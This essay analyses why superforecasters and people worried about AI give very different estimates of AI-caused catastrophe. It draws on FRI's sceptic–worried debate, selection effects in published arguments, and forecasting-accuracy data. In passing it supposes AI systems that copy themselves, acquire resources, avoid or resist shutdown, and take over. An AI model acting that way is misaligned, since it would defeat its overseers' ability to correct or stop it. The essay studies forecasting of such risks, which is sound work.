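Arvind Narayanan, an adviser to LEAP, and his co-author doubt that either approach deserves much trust. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody has a validated method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI, so the numbers may be just guesses. They think people trust such numbers too much because most probabilities people encounter come from a tested method. On this view, better recruitment would make a panel more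 representative without making its extinction forecast reliable. But the objection applies equally to Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 0.15%, so it is no reason to prefer the lower number.

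## A structured debate between AI sceptics and worried participants

If superforecasters give low estimates because they don't know the arguments for AI risk, spending weeks with people who believe those arguments should raise their estimates. FRI tried this in April and May 2023, after critics of the XPT complained that its participants had hardly engaged with each other. FRI brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In this format, the two sides try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

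FRI chose the participants for their views, so the study can't show how common either view is, only whether the disagreement persists after long discussion.

### How FRI chose and prepared the two sides

The sceptics had all taken part in the XPT, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. FRI picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

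For the worried side, FRI sought people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. Hadshar describes the worried participants as referrals from Open Philanthropy staff and the broader effective altruism community. Several had strong public records of forecasting short-run questions, so the superforecasters were not the only proven forecasters in the study.

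The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on how AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. FRI doesn't seem to have given the worried participants similar preparation in the sceptics' arguments.

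Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour on each of four others, some of which were fuller versions of questions from the first set.

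The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. FRI paid both groups by the hour, for up to ten hours a week.

### Forecasts before and after

FRI defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The table shows the participants' forecasts of whether AI will cause one by 2100.

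| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worried, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Worried, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 units to 5.3. Six sceptics raised their forecasts, one of them only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

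Even this small change overstates how much the two sides persuaded each other. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that FRI wouldn't count as one, and so may have been no less worried than before. The fifth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, and the sixth gave no reason.

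FRI's strict definition explains some of the gap, but not most of it. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the sceptics. That gap of 3.8 units is a little over a quarter smaller than the final gap on existential catastrophe.

The sceptics also disagreed with each other. Their final forecasts spanned 9.9 units of log-odds, almost twice the distance between the two groups' medians. The least sceptical member, who forecast 2%, was closer on this scale to the worried group's median than to the sceptics' median.

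### Whether the two sides understood each other

FRI tested four hypotheses about the disagreement. The first was that it persisted because participants had not engaged with each other's arguments. Scott Alexander, for example, had suspected that many people in the XPT had barely encountered the case for AI risk.

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The worried participants gave nearly the same arguments for scepticism as the sceptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk rests mostly on theory. The sceptics also gave a recognisable account of the worried participants' case, writing that nobody knows how to align AI, that progress has been faster than predicted, that competition makes developers careless, and that AI systems with very different goals may all seek resources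 and resist being switched off.

A commenter on Hadshar's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's case left out the first claim on that group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The omission could be important, because the claim is a direct reply to the sceptics' argument that extinction requires many steps. But FRI's report quotes only one worried participant making the claim, so it may not have been central to the debate.

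Seven of the eleven sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group, as did six of the worried participants. Three worried participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied, and some people thought the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence against the first hypothesis, but accept that a deeper understanding might take longer to develop. A survey answer can show that someone remembers an argument, but it is weaker evidence that they have thought through the replies to it.

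### Questions that could narrow the gap by 2030

The second hypothesis was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, some event by 2030 should bring their forecasts together. The most promising question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can, without human help, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

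Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was worried, put it at 22.9%.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Catastrophe, if yes | Catastrophe, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

FRI expected the answer to reduce the 22.7-point gap between Yael and Blake by about 1.2 points, or 5%. But a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because it would raise Yael's forecast and barely change Blake's. The expected reduction comes from the chance of a "no", which would lower Yael's forecast and leave a gap of about 19 points. Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does, so Blake expects the gap to shrink more, while Yael's probabilities imply no change on average.

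Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant would stay at 25%, so the original gap in log-odds would shrink by about 40%, far more than it did during the eight weeks of debate. So at least some sceptics would change their minds if they saw dangerous behaviour, even though theoretical arguments had not convinced them.

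People who expect their forecasts to change little aren't necessarily stubborn. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that they will soon put the risk at 1%, they should already put it at 0.2% or more. A forecaster who starts at 0.1% therefore can't, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%. FRI also asked about each crux separately, so it doesn't know how far several surprises together would move either group.

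For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median XPT superforecaster came to put extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 1%. The worried participants would be swayed more by five well-known alignment researchers. If at least three of them halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower their forecast to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs.

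Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, though it could also be deference. Either way, two people who know the same facts could keep disagreeing because they trust different experts. Belonging to a community could then help keep someone's estimate high or low long after they join, and a few weeks of debate with outsiders might not undo that influence.

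### Agreement about the longer term

The third hypothesis, that the groups disagreed about AI's long-term development, has more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried participants 88%. But some sceptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

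The two groups disagreed much more about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. When FRI asked them, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The question also covers futures in which people choose to leave decisions to AI systems that serve them well, so these dates are not forecasts of disaster.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme outcomes. The question covered extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median chance of at least one of these was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics, a difference of 0.4 in log-odds. FRI changed both the deadline and the outcomes, so it isn't clear how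 much each contributed.

The sceptics' 30% forecast over a thousand years can be consistent with their very low forecasts for this century. At a constant yearly rate, it would imply a chance of about 2.7% by 2100, and that includes outcomes much less severe than an existential catastrophe. One sceptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time for superintelligent AI to be built, become misaligned and try to kill everyone.

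The label "sceptic" is therefore slightly misleading. Many of these participants found their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". This complicates the idea that worried people select themselves into groups with high estimates, because someone could join an AI risk project out of concern and still put the chance of catastrophe this century below 1%.

### Differences in outlook and personality

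FRI's fourth hypothesis was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants often started from the history of other species. On most continents, many large mammals died out after humans arrived. On this view, humanity would be in similar danger from something much more intelligent than itself.

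The worried participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Both groups gave a 5% chance that experts would agree by 2030 on a way to solve the alignment problem in principle. If this happened, the worried group's median forecast of existential catastrophe would fall to 2%, but the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

This difference may have little to do with general outlook. One commenter on Hadshar's summary asked whether the worried participants trust long arguments on other subjects, or only when defending their views on AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. People with the same habits of thought could then look different because of the side they were defending. FRI would like to find out whether the difference appears in other debates,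 which would help to tell these explanations apart.

The evidence on personality is even weaker. FRI doesn't report having given anyone a personality test. Its staff noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by email, which suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried participants might be more open to new experiences. The differences in behaviour that staff noticed could appear even if the two groups had the same personalities on average, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are used to this kind of work, and many of the worried participants were researchers who may have had less time for it.

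### Sceptics chosen for their scepticism

The sceptics' median rose by only 0.2 units of log-odds after 80 hours of work. It would have had to rise by about 5 units to reach the 14% that Samotsvety's less engaged members gave for an AI takeover. A takeover is easier to bring about than an existential catastrophe as FRI defined it, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. The result counts against the view that these sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments. It also makes it less likely that a few weeks of reading and discussion turned Samotsvety's members from firm sceptics into worried forecasters. They may have been inclined towards their later views before they joined, as the selection explanation predicts.

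However, FRI had chosen sceptics who were unlikely to be persuaded. They had already spent months in the XPT, and they qualified as sceptics only if they ended it with a forecast below 1%. The arguments might have had more effect on forecasters with no settled view. FRI could test this by giving the same reading and calls to randomly chosen forecasters who had never studied AI risk, and comparing them with others who spent the time on something else.

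Eighty hours is also about two weeks of full-time work, so the debate can't show how years among worried colleagues would affect a sceptic's views. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether longer projects, with more background research and meetings in person, would work better.

FRI recruited the worried side largely through one network. If its members had learned the case for AI risk from the same people, their eleven forecasts provide less independent evidence than eleven forecasts usually would. The sceptics may also have heard only the version of the case popular in that network. A computer scientist with no ties to effective altruism might have worried for other reasons and persuaded different people. However, FRI deliberately looked for people who could explain the worried view clearly, so poor advocacy is not an obvious reason why the sceptics moved so little.

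The debate's failure to produce agreement doesn't show which side was right. A commenter on Hadshar's summary argued that it should count mainly against the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to convince intelligent people with good forecasting records. The commenter also thought the worried side had more reason to be biased, since AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. But FRI had invited these forecasters because they doubted the argument, so their continued doubt is much weaker evidence against it than doubt from randomly chosen superforecasters would have been.

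## Selection among arguments and among people who leave forecasting

The sceptics in FRI's debate prepared by reading material from people worried about AI. A reader can weigh such material carefully and still overestimate the risk if nobody has written down the counterarguments. Sempere gave this as one reason for distrusting very high estimates of AI risk.

### How missing arguments raise a careful reader's forecast

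In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky points out that the coin could then have almost any probability of favouring heads, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

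The listener hears the same true sentence however the speaker chose which flips to report, but the chance depends on that choice. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, the chance is 89%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%. If the speaker always names three heads when there are at least three, the report is weak evidence and the chance is 59%.

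Arguments about AI can work in the same way. Suppose that twenty arguments bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 60% chance of pointing towards danger if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if not. A reader who starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe should multiply the odds by 1.5 for each argument that points towards danger and divide them by 1.5 for each that points away. If ten point each way, someone who knew all twenty would stay at 5%.

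The table shows what happens when people publish only some of the arguments. In the middle row, they publish 90% of the arguments that point towards danger and 30% of those that point away from it.

| Published for danger | Published against | Forecast if the reader ignores the missing arguments | Forecast if the reader allows for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | 3 | 37% | 5% |
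| 10 | 0 | 75% | 5% |

The reader who reaches 75% judges each argument correctly but wrongly treats the ten missing considerations as uninformative. When people publish every argument for danger and none against, any missing consideration must point away from danger.

In the middle row, a missing consideration could point either way but probably points away from catastrophe. It has a 34% chance of being missing if a catastrophe is coming and a 46% chance if not, so each missing consideration should lower the odds of catastrophe by about 26%. Adjusting for eight of them brings the forecast from 37% back to 5%.

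To make this correction, the reader has to know how many arguments are missing and how people decide what to publish. A reader who thought four were missing would estimate 15%, and one who thought twelve were missing would estimate 1.6%. Real arguments also overlap, so multiplying the odds for each one shifts the reader's estimate too far even before the correction.

In the middle row, ignoring the missing arguments raises the forecast by 2.4 units of log-odds, nearly as much as the 2.7-unit gap between Samotsvety's takeover forecast and the XPT superforecasters' catastrophe forecast. I invented the publication rates, so this shows only that a filter could have a large effect.

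Such a filter can arise even if everyone is honest. If researchers write up whatever alarms them, and people who find nothing alarming move on to other subjects, readers get a one-sided sample. When an author does want to persuade, a few concessions don't prove that the rest is balanced. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Dziuda models an expert who may conceal arguments from a decision maker who is aware of that possibility. The expert favours one side but still reveals some unfavourable information, because an honest expert would rarely have arguments for only one side.

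News about AI can mislead in a similar way. Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes situations in which everything that happens is evidence for one side, and the evidence for the other side is that nothing happens. He says in *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress* that a forecaster should ideally make a tiny update on every day that nothing happens. Suppose alarming news has a 10% chance of arriving on any day if AI is dangerous and 5% if it is safe. A day with alarming news doubles the odds of danger, and about 13 days without any cancel out that increase. Someone who reacts only to the news will become steadily more worried whether AI is dangerous or safe.

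### How one-sided the published arguments are

Some published arguments against AI risk were written for readers who already worry about it. AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default", and one of them summarised the conversations in an alignment research newsletter, under the title *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. On the EA Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that most doomsday scenarios rely on compounding assumptions and intuitive leaps. Outside the movement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

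These examples rule out the bottom row of the table, where nobody publishes any opposing arguments, but not the middle row. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, describes the field as more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. The interviewer found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that misaligned AI takeover is the main threat. But some dissenters may have worried about other dangers from AI, so hearing more from them would not necessarily lower a reader's forecast.

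AI companies can filter arguments in the opposite direction. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described lawyers, policy staff and communications staff combing through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and said this affects which projects researchers are willing to start. Evidence of danger could therefore be missing too, and a reader who corrected only for the enthusiasm of AI safety researchers would then underestimate the risk.

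A list of earlier forecasts can be a biased sample. People who publish estimates of existential risk from AI have usually taken the risk seriously enough to study it, so those who dismiss it would rarely appear on the list. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter noted that FRI had shown XPT participants a list of previous estimates, mostly around 5%, and suggested that the experts had anchored on these numbers while the superforecasters were more willing to depart from them.

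Selection among arguments less easily explains the gap between forecasting groups. Samotsvety's members and Good Judgment's reviewers both read Carlsmith's report but gave very different forecasts. A biased set of arguments could have misled both groups, but it would make their forecasts differ only if they had read different things elsewhere or made different allowances for the missing arguments. In the invented example, two people who read the same twelve arguments can end up at 37% and 5%.

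This could also explain why the sceptics in FRI's debate were so stubborn. Someone who expects to hear persuasive arguments whether or not AI is dangerous should change their view little when they hear them. But Yudkowsky warns against using this to dismiss any unwelcome argument. People who already know their own side's best arguments have no reason to assume there are more they haven't heard, so an opposing argument should still count. By the end of the debate, FRI's sceptics could describe both cases well, so they had less excuse to discount the worried side's arguments as a biased sample.

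FRI could test how much forecasters' reading affects their estimates by paying capable writers to produce the strongest cases for and against AI risk, then randomly assigning forecasters to read one, both or neither. If those who read only the case for AI risk gave much higher estimates than those who read both, published arguments could be raising estimates even in groups that were recruited fairly.

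### Vague concepts and missing hypotheses

A balanced set of arguments can still produce a poor forecast if its terms are vague. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". "Existential risk" can mean extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential. Sempere thinks "disempowering humanity" stays ambiguous even when forecasters ask several overlapping questions about it.

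Vague terms are most harmful when an argument uses the same term in several steps. Suppose "disempowerment" could mean that AI makes most important decisions, which has a 50% chance of happening, or that people can no longer resist AI at all, which has a 10% chance. Suppose also that extinction has a 10% chance of following the milder kind and a 50% chance of following the severe kind. A forecaster who uses either meaning throughout gets a 5% chance of extinction. One who uses the mild meaning in the first step and the severe one in the second gets 25%, and one who does the reverse gets 1%. So vague terms make forecasts less reliable, but not necessarily too high.

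Ben Garfinkel describes how vagueness could keep risk estimates high. He observes that the existential risk community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending very badly. For climate change, researchers can then refine that guess by studying the effects of past temperature changes. The case for AI risk relies more on loose analogies and ambiguous concepts, so research may not bring the first guess down even if the risk is small. But the estimate would also stay at 10% if that were the true risk, so the pattern doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI.

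Forecasters who ignore theory and rely on history still face these problems, because they first have to choose a reference class, a set of past events to compare AI with. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts this with car insurance, where the choice of past data might change a risk estimate by 20%. For AI, choosing between past technologies and past species extinctions changes the estimate far more.

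Sempere also suspects that forecasters may not be considering the correct hypothesis about AI. Weighing arguments correctly only shows which of the available hypotheses fits best. He points out that observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied AI risk for years, failed to predict the rise of large language models. He adds that some people with strong views on AI risk aren't willing to bet on short-term events, so their views may not be tested before a catastrophe. A one-sided set of arguments could then go uncorrected for a long time.

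### The dispute over incentives

In the EA Forum discussion of the XPT, one commenter claimed that AI safety workers have "a giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger of AI, and that people who overestimate it are more likely to become AI safety experts. The first claim is about influence, because the incentive starts when someone takes the job, and the second is about selection.

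Another participant objected that many of the AI experts FRI had recruited didn't seem to have thought much about existential risk, though the participant later became less sure of this. Someone else was baffled by the idea that AI safety pays so well, and wrote that it wouldn't make the top 1,000 careers for a person who wanted to be rich and famous. Someone replied that safety workers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high.

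The best response in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* was a commenter's objection that the argument is too easy to adapt. AI developers gain money and status if people think the risk is low, so the same reasoning would show that they understate it. It would also apply to experts on nuclear war and climate change. The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning might play some role, but wanted more evidence before treating it as an explanation.

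Such an incentive could help explain why the XPT's nuclear experts were more worried about nuclear war than the superforecasters were, but so could selection or knowledge. Incentives can't explain high forecasts by people who don't work on AI safety. Comparing people's forecasts from before and after they took AI safety jobs would help separate these explanations, because an incentive that comes with the job can't affect the earlier forecasts.

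Selection into the field is easier to believe. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a commenter compares citing surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI to claiming that most philosophers are theists based on the views of specialists in philosophy of religion. People who believe in God have more reason than others to specialise in that subject.

### Forecasters who leave for AI safety

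The person who doubted that AI safety pays well also pointed out that selection can work in both directions. Forecasters who put the chance of doom above 1% may already have become AI safety researchers, leaving less worried people in general forecasting.

A large share of superforecasters would have to have left to explain the XPT gap. Suppose the log-odds of the 89 superforecasters' forecasts follow a bell curve around their median of 0.38%, with a standard deviation of 2.2. About 74 of them would be below the AI experts' 3% and 15 above it. For the median to have been 3% before anyone left, another 59 superforecasters, all above 3%, would have to have left, or about 40% of the original group. If only ten such people had left, the original median would have been about 0.5%.

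A forecaster's move into AI safety can also lower the average forecast of both generalists and specialists. If a superforecaster who says 3% leaves a group that averages 1% and joins one that averages 20%, both averages fall. So departures don't always widen the gap between the two groups, even though they make the generalists look less worried.

No one appears to have counted how many forecasters have moved from ordinary forecasting into AI research. Eli Lifland, who gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover, took up AI forecasting research and came to consider in-depth research generally more important than ordinary forecasting, but he kept his affiliation with Samotsvety. A worried forecaster can therefore turn to AI work and still belong to a group whose forecasts people quote. Samotsvety notes in its list of achievements that it reduced its participation on INFER in 2022, but doesn't explain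 why.

People also leave forecasting for reasons unrelated to AI. Sempere notes that forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all, so hobbyists give up more income by staying as their careers advance. Their departure could still affect AI forecasts if people who know AI well can earn the most elsewhere, but those people might be more or less worried about AI than the forecasters who stay.

To count how many good forecasters moved into AI safety, researchers would need to start with a list of people who had good records by some date, such as everyone certified as a superforecaster by 2018. They could then find out who had moved and compare that group's early AI forecasts with everyone else's. Interviewing only people who now work in AI safety would miss worried forecasters who did not move.

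### Different groups of good forecasters

Sempere treats the disagreement between his team and the XPT superforecasters as a warning about how organisers choose among good short-run forecasters. An organiser can get a very different median by inviting different people with similar track records.

Choosing forecasters by their track records can favour those who underestimate the risk of rare disasters. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic, each year. The first one takes 50 years on average, and until then forecasters who say nearly 0% have better records than those who correctly say 2%. There is an 82% chance that no catastrophe happens in the first ten years.

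The advantage on each question is tiny. If nothing happens, a forecast of 2% has a Brier score only 0.0004 worse than a forecast of 0%, so a few such questions would rarely determine who becomes a superforecaster. A general habit of expecting little change could matter more.

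## Whether accurate forecasters give higher or lower AI risk estimates

A forecaster who habitually expects little change should be less accurate when things do change, and AI has changed a great deal since 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, several of them about AI. If better forecasting explains the higher estimates of AI risk, participants who scored well on these questions should have given higher estimates.

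### The XPT questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares scores on the resolved questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. It reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores varied. Superforecasters had almost the same accuracy as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

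Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't outperform the trend rule.

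Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
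| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would together favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the real ratio is much smaller.

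Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes FRI as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of 2030 performance on the three language tests. Apparently, the groups had similar medians but still gave very different odds of unusually fast progress.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On both climate and AI, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate only on AI, so the two groups could be about equally accurate overall despite a real difference in outlook.

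Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would probably not bring their estimate of extinction risk into line with the AI experts'. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, while the experts put it at 3%. Moving from 0.38% to 1% closes a little under half of the gap in log-odds, and the experts might also raise their estimate if they assumed AGI by 2070. The benchmark results make AGI by 2070 more likely but not certain, so a superforecaster who changed only their view of AI progress should raise their estimate to less than 1%. Someone who took the results as a reason to distrust their whole picture of AI could raise it further.

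### Accuracy and long-run risk in the same participants

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

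A result close to zero doesn't rule out a weak relationship. With all 169 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, and with the 111 or so who seem to have finished, the margin is nearly 0.2. Accuracy over 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, particularly when many of the questions depend on the same trends, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and estimated risk would show up as about 0.18, which the XPT could easily miss.

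General forecasting accuracy can't explain much of why the XPT's AI experts were more worried than its superforecasters. The two groups' measured accuracy differed by 0.18 standard deviations. Even if accuracy completely determined how worried people were, that difference would account for only 0.4 units of log-odds, or a fifth of the 2.1-unit gap on extinction from AI. This assumes that forecasts had a spread of about 2.2 units, which would be needed for affiliation to explain the XPT's medians. The true figure should be much lower than 0.4, since the correlation between accuracy and worry was close to zero. Knowledge of AI in particular might explain more, but four related outcomes are too few to measure it well.

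The same data do not support the opposite claim, that worried people are poor forecasters. Karger and colleagues found that participants who argued strongly for AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people may search more freely for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they don't risk an embarrassing score. But an unbiased forecaster who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2045 would show the same pattern, because they have no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

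### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new generation of forecasting tournaments, argues that long-run debates tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh clashing claims. Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so researchers have looked for other ways to judge forecasters. One is intersubjective accuracy, which measures how well a person predicts other people's forecasts. The XPT paid participants partly for this, using a method called reciprocal scoring. Astral Codex Ten notes that earlier experiments had validated the method.

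Reciprocal scoring is meant to encourage careful thought about the question itself. Suppose two teams each forecast the chance of a nuclear war, and each earns money for matching the other's answer. If the teams can't communicate and each believes the other is sensible, each team's best strategy is to work out the most reasonable forecast and submit it. The method works less well when the teams already know roughly what the other thinks. A team that believes the chance is 10% but knows the other will answer 1% earns more by submitting 1%.

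The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT participants with the highest intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who best predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower risk estimates. If predicting others well is a sign of good judgment, this favours the sceptics. But people often use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, and that alone could produce the result.

Suppose the median forecast of extinction from AI is 0.4%. A sceptic who believes 0.01% guesses that the median is 0.1%, and a worried participant who believes 20% guesses 5%, because each assumes that others lean the same way. The sceptic is wrong by 0.3 percentage points and the worried participant by 4.6, so the sceptic looks much better at predicting others. But a guess that is too low can't miss by more than 0.4 points, while one that is too high can miss by almost 100. In log-odds the errors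 are closer, at 1.4 and 2.6 units, so the size of the sceptic's advantage depends on the scale. The sceptic gets the better score on either scale, and would do so even if AI later caused human extinction.

The XPT provides some evidence for this explanation. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk expected other participants' long-range AI forecasts to be higher than they were. Someone whose friends and colleagues mostly worry about AI could easily make this mistake. It would show that their circle is unrepresentative, which is a reason to suspect selection, but not that the circle is wrong about AI.

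Intersubjective accuracy may still measure something useful, because a person who can't predict what informed sceptics believe may not have understood their arguments and could be overconfident as a result. The resolved questions could be used to test this. If the participants who best predicted each other's views also best predicted AI benchmarks and hydrogen prices, the measure would deserve more weight on questions about 2100.

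### The top performers in Scott Alexander's contests

Since the XPT found no clear relationship, people who think better forecasters are more worried have pointed to other evidence. Scott Alexander runs an annual contest in which readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, give probabilities for events in the coming year. In the 2022 contest, 508 people answered up to 71 questions. The 2023 contest had about 3,300 entrants and 50 questions, such as whether Joe Biden would be the leading candidate in the Democratic primary.

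The table gives percentile ranks from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) and Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). Higher is better.

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all participants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety | – | 98th |
| Metaculus | – | 99.5th |

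Peter Wildeford, whose request had led to Samotsvety's forecast of AI takeover, also did well. He came 20th in 2022. In 2023 he came 65th among entrants who could spend at most five minutes on each question, and 12th among those who had no time limit and could see everyone else's answers. A scoring change later moved him to second in the latter group, behind FRI's Ezra Karger, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320*.

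A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that Samotsvety, Metaculus and Wildeford had all given higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter thought there was a decent chance that some groups reliably beat superforecasters and also put AI risk higher, but warned that the sample was small and badly confounded by community. They added that they might have noticed the pattern because their own estimates were high.

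Using the 70th percentile exaggerates the lead over superforecasters, because it describes a typical individual, whereas Metaculus's forecast combined many people's answers. Combining answers nearly always improves accuracy. The XPT's 0.38% is also a combined forecast, the median of a large group, so it is fairer to use the superforecasters' average forecast, which was nearly as accurate as Samotsvety's entry.

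The people who earned these scores were also mostly different from those who forecast AI catastrophe. One member of Samotsvety produced the team's 2023 entry and consulted the others on it, while eleven members contributed to its 25% forecast of AI takeover. Metaculus's contest entry came from users answering questions about ordinary news, and only a few hundred users answer the Ragnarök questions. Of the three, only Wildeford is an individual with both a score and an opinion on AI catastrophe.

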